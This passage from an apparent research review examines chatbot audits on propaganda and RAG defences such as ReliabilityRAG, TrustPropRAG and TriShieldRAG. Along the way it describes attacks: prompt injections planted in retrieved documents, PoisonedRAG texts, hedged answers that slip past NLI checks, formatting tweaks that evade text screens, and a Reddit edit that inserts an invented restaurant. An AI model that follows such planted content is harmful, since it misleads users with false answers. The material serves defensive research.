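| Asks the chatbot to play a role, such as a pro-Russian analyst | 53.3% |

An audit of the same chatbots on the same stories could therefore report a failure rate of 4% or 53% depending on the type of question, or 22% with equal numbers of each type. The role-play questions don't measure whether a chatbot can find the truth, because the user is asking for propaganda. Better sources wouldn't necessarily stop the chatbot from writing it.

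The results also depend on the choice of stories. Of the 12 wrong answers to neutral questions, 11 were about one story, which claimed that world-famous artists had criticised Armenia's prime minister. The chatbots got that story wrong in 11 of 24 answers (46%), compared with about 1 in 144 for the other six stories. The difference between neutral and leading questions is therefore too uncertain to show that a false premise makes a chatbot more careful, though Hovhannisyan and colleagues offer that as one possible explanation.

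In FDD's *Surveying Foreign Influence in AI Tools* (2026), a transcript of a Washington event, a speaker describes research in which chatbots cited more Russian propaganda as the questions became more biased. This might be because biased questions contain the words propaganda sites use, which makes those sites easier to find. A chatbot can cite such a site and still reject its claim, so an audit that counts citations can give a different result from one that checks the answers' claims.

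In one audit by ISD, a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, the language of a question had little effect on how often Russian state-attributed sources appeared. They appeared in 12 of 60 results for questions in Spanish and Italian and 9 of 60 in German and French. The much larger gap in the Latvian study was between Russian and other languages, so ISD's result may not apply to people who ask in Russian.

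### What the audits reveal about sources

Demos's audit can't show how many of the bad answers came from retrieval. *Haversack of RAG*, a flyingpenguin blog post hostile to the audit, objects that the models could have learned the claims in training. If they did, blocking a site from search results wouldn't remove those claims from the models. Running the same questions with web search turned off would help separate the effects of retrieval from those of training.

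The blog also disputes some of the evidence that the organisation deliberately targeted AI systems. Demos found that 98% of the pages it audited let AI crawlers take unlimited text, but flyingpenguin points out that a standard WordPress plugin adds this kind of setting automatically and that Demos's own web page has it. The setting is poor evidence of intent, although it makes a page easier for AI systems to use.

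A stronger finding is that the models cited the organisation's material through 437 different links, on a network of sites that made one source look like many independent ones. Such copies might also sway a model by repetition alone, as the identical tables did in Schuster and colleagues' test.

NPR's test offers some evidence that weak sources make answers worse. State-controlled and state-aligned sites appeared more often in Claude's failed answers than in its successful ones. NPR also cites a working paper by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich, which found that AI tools gave inaccurate information more often when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones were scarce.

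Neither finding shows that removing the weak sources would have fixed the answers. An obscure claim may have few good sources and also be hard to check, so a chatbot could fail on it whether or not it read a state-run site. In NPR's comparison, chatbots left a false story unchallenged less often than a first page of ordinary search results did. State-controlled and state-aligned sites appeared at a similar rate in both, so the chatbots' advantage probably came from how they used their sources.

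The AI summaries above search results left false stories unchallenged more often than the links did. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, while Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of the ones they addressed. Bing produced a summary for fewer than half of the questions, so its result is based on a small number of answers.

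## Can source checks and content checks be combined?

A system can compare the claims in the documents it retrieves and use the documents' standing to settle disagreements. RA-RAG does this by giving more weight to votes from sources with a better record. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) relies mainly on the texts. It looks for the largest group of documents that don't contradict each other and uses the order of the search results to break ties.

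### Finding the largest consistent set

The model first answers the question from each document separately, and the system drops any document for which the model answers "I don't know". A second, smaller model then compares every pair of answers using natural language inference (NLI), which classifies whether one statement supports another, contradicts it or does neither. The system links two documents if the smaller model assigns a probability of at least 50% to a contradiction between their answers.

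The system then searches for the largest set of documents with no links between them. It can try every subset, since ten documents have 1,024 and 20 have about a million, which a computer can check in milliseconds. The model then writes its answer from the full text of the documents in the chosen set. This suits long answers better than RobustRAG's keyword method does.

In Shen and colleagues' example, five documents are numbered by rank, and an attacker has corrupted two of them. The largest sets of documents that don't contradict each other are {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2, 5}. Documents 3 and 5 must contradict each other, because otherwise 1, 2, 3 and 5 would form a larger set, and document 4 must contradict 1 or 2. The system breaks the tie by choosing the set with the higher-ranked documents, so it keeps 1, 2 and 3.

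This result is right if the attacker wrote documents 4 and 5. The NLI model found no contradiction between document 5 and the honest documents 1 and 2, but the ranking still led the rule to remove document 5. If the attacker had written documents 3 and 4 instead, the same rule would have kept document 3.

Rank only breaks ties between sets of the same size, so three planted documents at the bottom of the results are chosen over two honest ones at the top, provided that the planted ones agree with each other.

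### What the guarantee covers

Shen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the chance that a planted document gets into the chosen set shrinks exponentially as the number of retrieved documents grows. The proof assumes that the attacker controls at most a fifth of the documents and that the NLI model's errors on different pairs are independent. The model must also rarely report a contradiction between two honest answers, and usually detect one between an honest answer and a planted one. With ten documents, two of them planted, one choice of the theorem's constants allows about 3% false alarms and 23% missed contradictions.

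The limit on false alarms gets stricter as the set grows. With the same constants, the limit for 100 documents is only 0.3%, so a larger set needs a more accurate NLI model. The model used in the experiments is 91% accurate on a standard test and 70% accurate on a deliberately hard one. These figures make it doubtful that the theorem's conditions hold, although they aren't the error rates the theorem uses. The researchers' simulations are more reassuring. With 5% false alarms and 20% or 40% missed contradictions, a planted document almost never got into the chosen set until the attacker controlled about three of ten documents, or seven of 20.

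However, the theorem counts only documents that are relevant to the question. In the search results that Shen and colleagues collected, only 19–31% of documents on average contained the correct answer word for word. If two or three honest documents out of ten have the answer, an attacker with a single page controls a third or a quarter of the relevant ones.

### Sampling from a larger set

Trying every subset of 50 documents would take far too long, so Shen and colleagues use samples. Each document gets 0.9 times the weight of the one ranked above it. The system draws 20 pairs of documents, using the weights as probabilities. The model answers from each pair, and the system looks for the largest consistent set among the 20 answers.

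The first document has 10% of the total weight, more than the last 28 documents combined. It has a 99% chance of appearing in at least one pair, compared with 2% for the 50th. (These chances rise when the system drops irrelevant documents.)

Suppose planted documents have 10% of the weight. A pair is then free of them 0.9² = 81% of the time, and the chance that at least half of the 20 pairs are clean is at least

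1 − e^(−2 × 20 × (0.81 − 0.5)²) = 97.9%

But half is enough only if the NLI model makes no mistakes. If it does make mistakes, the theorem requires that at most a fifth of the answers be bad, and by the same formula, guaranteeing 97.9% would then take about 19,000 pairs.

An attacker can also exploit the NLI model by planting an answer that hedges between the right answer and the wrong one, since it rarely contradicts either. When Shen and colleagues tried this with the first of 50 documents, the planted document got into the chosen set for 72% of questions, compared with 61% for an ordinary attack. But the hedged attack was less harmful, and accuracy didn't fall, because the answering model usually picked the right answer of the two.

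### Results on small models

The main experiments used search results from Google and replaced one document with a prompt injection that told the model to give a wrong answer. These are the percentages of correct answers to 100 news questions from RealtimeQA, with ten documents per question:

| Model | Defence | No attack | First document attacked | Tenth document attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
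| Mistral-7B | None | 64 | 49 | 12 |
| Mistral-7B | RobustRAG | 56 | 53 | 55 |
| Mistral-7B | ReliabilityRAG | 70 | 68 | 60 |
| GPT-4o-mini | None | 77 | 49 | 64 |
| GPT-4o-mini | RobustRAG | 71 | 68 | 70 |
| GPT-4o-mini | ReliabilityRAG | 76 | 70 | 76 |

ReliabilityRAG gave good protection with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy. On a biography-writing task without an attack, GPT-4o-mini scored 80 out of 100 with ReliabilityRAG and 61 with RobustRAG. The results were similar when the planted document contained a false claim instead of an instruction. With ten documents, ReliabilityRAG raised the time per question on Mistral-7B from 0.17 to 0.61 seconds, mostly because the model has to process each document separately.

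Protection was usually weaker when the attacker controlled the top document, as expected, because the method favours that document. Mistral-7B's result in the table is an exception, and the researchers suspect that this model is influenced more by whatever comes last in its prompt. With the sampling version, however, attacks on Mistral-7B succeeded for about 22% of questions when the planted document ranked first and 1% when it ranked last. RobustRAG resisted attacks on the first document better than this method did.

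One of the researchers' checks raises doubts about how much the contradiction test contributes. They reversed half of the NLI model's verdicts at random, so that the verdicts carried no information. Mistral-7B still answered 51% of questions correctly when the tenth document was the planted one, compared with 60% with a working NLI model and 12% without a defence. Shen and colleagues take this as a sign of robustness, but it also suggests that most of the gain in this test came from dropping documents and favouring higher-ranked ones, which would often remove a planted document in tenth place by chance.

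### Later tests

Mistral-7B and GPT-4o-mini are small and now old. *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Li and Chen, 2026) tested a version of ReliabilityRAG with GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 on corpora that included false documents. Averaged over the three models, this version raised accuracy by 8–18 percentage points compared with no defence, depending on the dataset and retriever. So the method probably still helps larger models.

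ReliabilityRAG does much worse against several planted texts. Jiao and colleagues found that when three of ten documents were planted on HotpotQA, it cut the attack success rate on GPT-4o from 32% to 16%. When five were planted, attacks succeeded 46% of the time with the defence and 30% without it. Five of ten is well beyond the theorem's limit, but the attacker in PoisonedRAG planted only five short texts.

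In *Consistency Is the Attack Surface*, Li, Guo and Xu (2026) planted three passages per question and gave Qwen2.5-7B the top five retrieved passages. With a simplified version of ReliabilityRAG, attacks succeeded 23% of the time when one planted passage was retrieved, 52% with two and 59% with three. Overall, the defence lowered attack success only from 58% to 51%, and accuracy without an attack fell from 33% to 22%.

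How often an attacker can outnumber the honest documents depends on the search. When Li and colleagues added their passages directly to the list of candidates, all three reached the top five for 53% of questions. When the passages first had to get through an ordinary keyword search, this fell to 20%. (Both groups were promoting rival defences, though the pattern is what the theorem would lead one to expect.)

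Combined checks can fail together if they all depend on the same documents. *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) combined a text screen, a ranking that took account of each document's origin, and a vote among models from three companies. This cut the success rate of the PoisonedRAG attack on Natural Questions from 79% to 1%. But an attacker who knew how the text screen worked could get past it by changing only the documents' formatting, and then succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 56% with no defence. The three models had read the same poisoned documents, so they mostly gave the same wrong answer.

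### Does a high rank show reliability?

ReliabilityRAG's tie-break makes sense only if attackers find it hard to reach the top of the results. Shen and colleagues argue that it is hard, because search engines have fought spam for more than two decades. But the experiments don't test this, because the researchers chose the planted document's position themselves.

The researchers also replaced Google's order with one from a model that scores relevance, because Google's extracts were often cut off. The order in the experiments therefore reflected how well a text matched the question, which an attacker can control, as PoisonedRAG showed. Google's own order would be harder to manipulate, but it relies partly on links between pages, which are a poor guide to accuracy.

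The sampling version of Shen and colleagues' method can use explicit ratings instead of rank. Expert ratings or reliability priors would fit the argument better than rank, but the researchers didn't test the method with either.

The method also gives each document a vote, so five pages from one site get five votes. Having the model answer once per source, as RA-RAG does, would prevent this.

### When a planted text contradicts nothing

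The theorem assumes that planted answers usually contradict honest ones. Shen and colleagues justify this by arguing that an attacker who wants to promote a product has to make the answer differ from what honest documents support. That argument works for a question with one answer, such as which car sells best in the United States, but not for a question that can be answered with a list.

Zhang and colleagues give the example of a request for the best Mexican restaurants near Austin. The clean report listed several real restaurants. After the researchers added a sentence to a Reddit page, the report still listed real restaurants but also included an invented one. Documents that recommend different restaurants don't contradict each other, so the NLI model should find no conflict. A document that contradicts no others belongs to every largest consistent set, because adding it never creates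 a contradiction. ReliabilityRAG would therefore always keep the altered page.

A stricter test that treated different recommendations as contradictory would also find contradictions between honest reviewers. Shen and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem, that the method may keep only one point of view when a question has several valid answers. They suggest that a future version could detect such cases and present each view.

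A source check could help here. The system could include a recommendation only if two independent sources make it, or tell the user that it comes from a single anonymous comment. Requiring two sources would exclude the invented restaurant, but also a real one that opened last month. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Shen and colleagues tested such a rule.

### Spreading a few human judgements

Li and Chen's own method, TrustPropRAG, starts with human judgements of whether particular documents are reliable and spreads those judgements to related documents, without using search rank. TrustRank similarly spreads trust from hand-checked sites along links.

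Two documents are related if they share a source, or if an NLI model finds that they support or contradict each other. Every document i gets a trust score τᵢ between 0 and 1, and the system chooses the scores that minimise the sum of three terms:

- w(τᵢ − τⱼ)² for each pair that supports each other or shares a source
- w(τᵢ + τⱼ − 1)² for each pair that contradicts each other
- (τᵢ − yᵢ)² for each document that a person has judged, where yᵢ is 0.9 for reliable and 0.1 for unreliable

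The weight w reflects confidence in the relation. Suppose someone judges document A reliable, B comes from the same site as A, and C contradicts B. Scores of 0.9 for A, 0.9 for B and 0.1 for C make every term zero, so judging A alone produces scores for all three documents. In general, a judgement has less influence with each additional relation between the judged document and the one being scored.

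The second term has a flaw, because a false document can gain trust by contradicting another false one. If a fourth document, D, contradicts only C, the best score for D is 0.9, even though C and D could both be wrong.

The system calculates trust scores before anyone asks a question. It then ranks documents by 0.6 × trust + 0.4 × similarity, keeps the top five and tells the model how far to trust each one. The researchers tested it on 300 questions from each of three datasets, with 805 to 1,037 documents per dataset. Half of the questions had false documents written by PoisonedRAG's method, and 30% of the documents had a judgement. The system was 3–11 percentage points more accurate than the best rival in each test.

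The rivals had no human judgements to use, so a comparison between versions of TrustPropRAG is fairer. These results are for GPT-4o-mini on two of the datasets:

| Version | Correct answers | Factual documents in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 31% | 51% |
| Judgements affect only the judged documents | 36% | 62% |
| Judgements spread through support and contradiction | 44% | 79% |
| Judgements also spread through shared sources | 49% | 92% |

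Spreading the judgements clearly helped in these tests, but the last row is too optimistic. These two datasets don't record where documents came from, so the researchers invented the sources. Because they never put factual and false documents in the same source, a single judgement could reveal the quality of the whole source. On a trusted forum, the same rule would raise the trust score of a planted comment because it shares a source with honest ones.

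The judgements were also artificial, because the researchers took them from the known labels of a random sample of documents. Accuracy still improved when they made 40% of the judgements wrong at random, and judging only 10% of documents gave much of the benefit. Neither test covers an attacker who uses fake accounts to mark their own documents as reliable. Judging even 10% of documents would be a lot of work for a large corpus and impossible for the open web.

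Li and Chen also tested 100 questions on which real web pages disagree. GPT-4o-mini answered 59% correctly with TrustPropRAG, 56% with ReliabilityRAG and 48% without a defence. The three-question difference between the two methods could easily be due to chance. Although this test is small, it is the more relevant one for honest errors because nobody wrote the conflicting pages for the experiment.

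### Which checks help with which problem

A combined method needs at least one check that catches the attack or error. An attack through a captured account is especially hard to detect when the change is tiny. Mohanty and colleagues describe research on insiders who alter one number in a legitimate document. This barely changes the document's vector, so a filter that compares vectors can't detect it. Comparing the number with an independent record, if one exists, could reveal the change.

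In the table, "tested" means that someone measured the effect on retrieval or answers, and "argued" means that the claim rests only on how the methods work. The accuracy figures are for ReliabilityRAG with GPT-4o-mini on RealtimeQA. They come from attacks on the tenth document, a rough stand-in for an unknown site, and on the first document, a rough stand-in for a captured account.

| Problem | Source checks | Content checks | Both |
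|---|---|---|---|
| New unknown site | An allowlist keeps it out (argued). Reliability priors removed few misleading documents (tested). | Clustering catches several similar texts but is weak against one or two (tested). | Accuracy was 76%, against 64% undefended (tested). |
| Post on a trusted forum | Blocking the forum stops it but loses honest posts (tested). | Perplexity filters fail (tested). A capable model might spot covert promotion (argued). | Requiring a second independent source would stop a single post (argued). |
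| Captured trusted account | The old rating protects the attacker until someone changes it (argued). | Filters that compare vectors miss a changed number (tested). Independent records could reveal it (argued). | Accuracy was 70%, against 49% undefended (tested). |
| Honest error by a good source | A high rating promotes the error (argued). | A majority vote corrects scattered errors (tested on artificial sources). | RA-RAG's weighted vote helps more when several sources are bad (tested on artificial sources). |
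| Data void | Using only curated articles left about half of questions unanswered (tested). | There is little or nothing to compare the text with (argued). | The system can answer with a warning that names the weak source (argued). |
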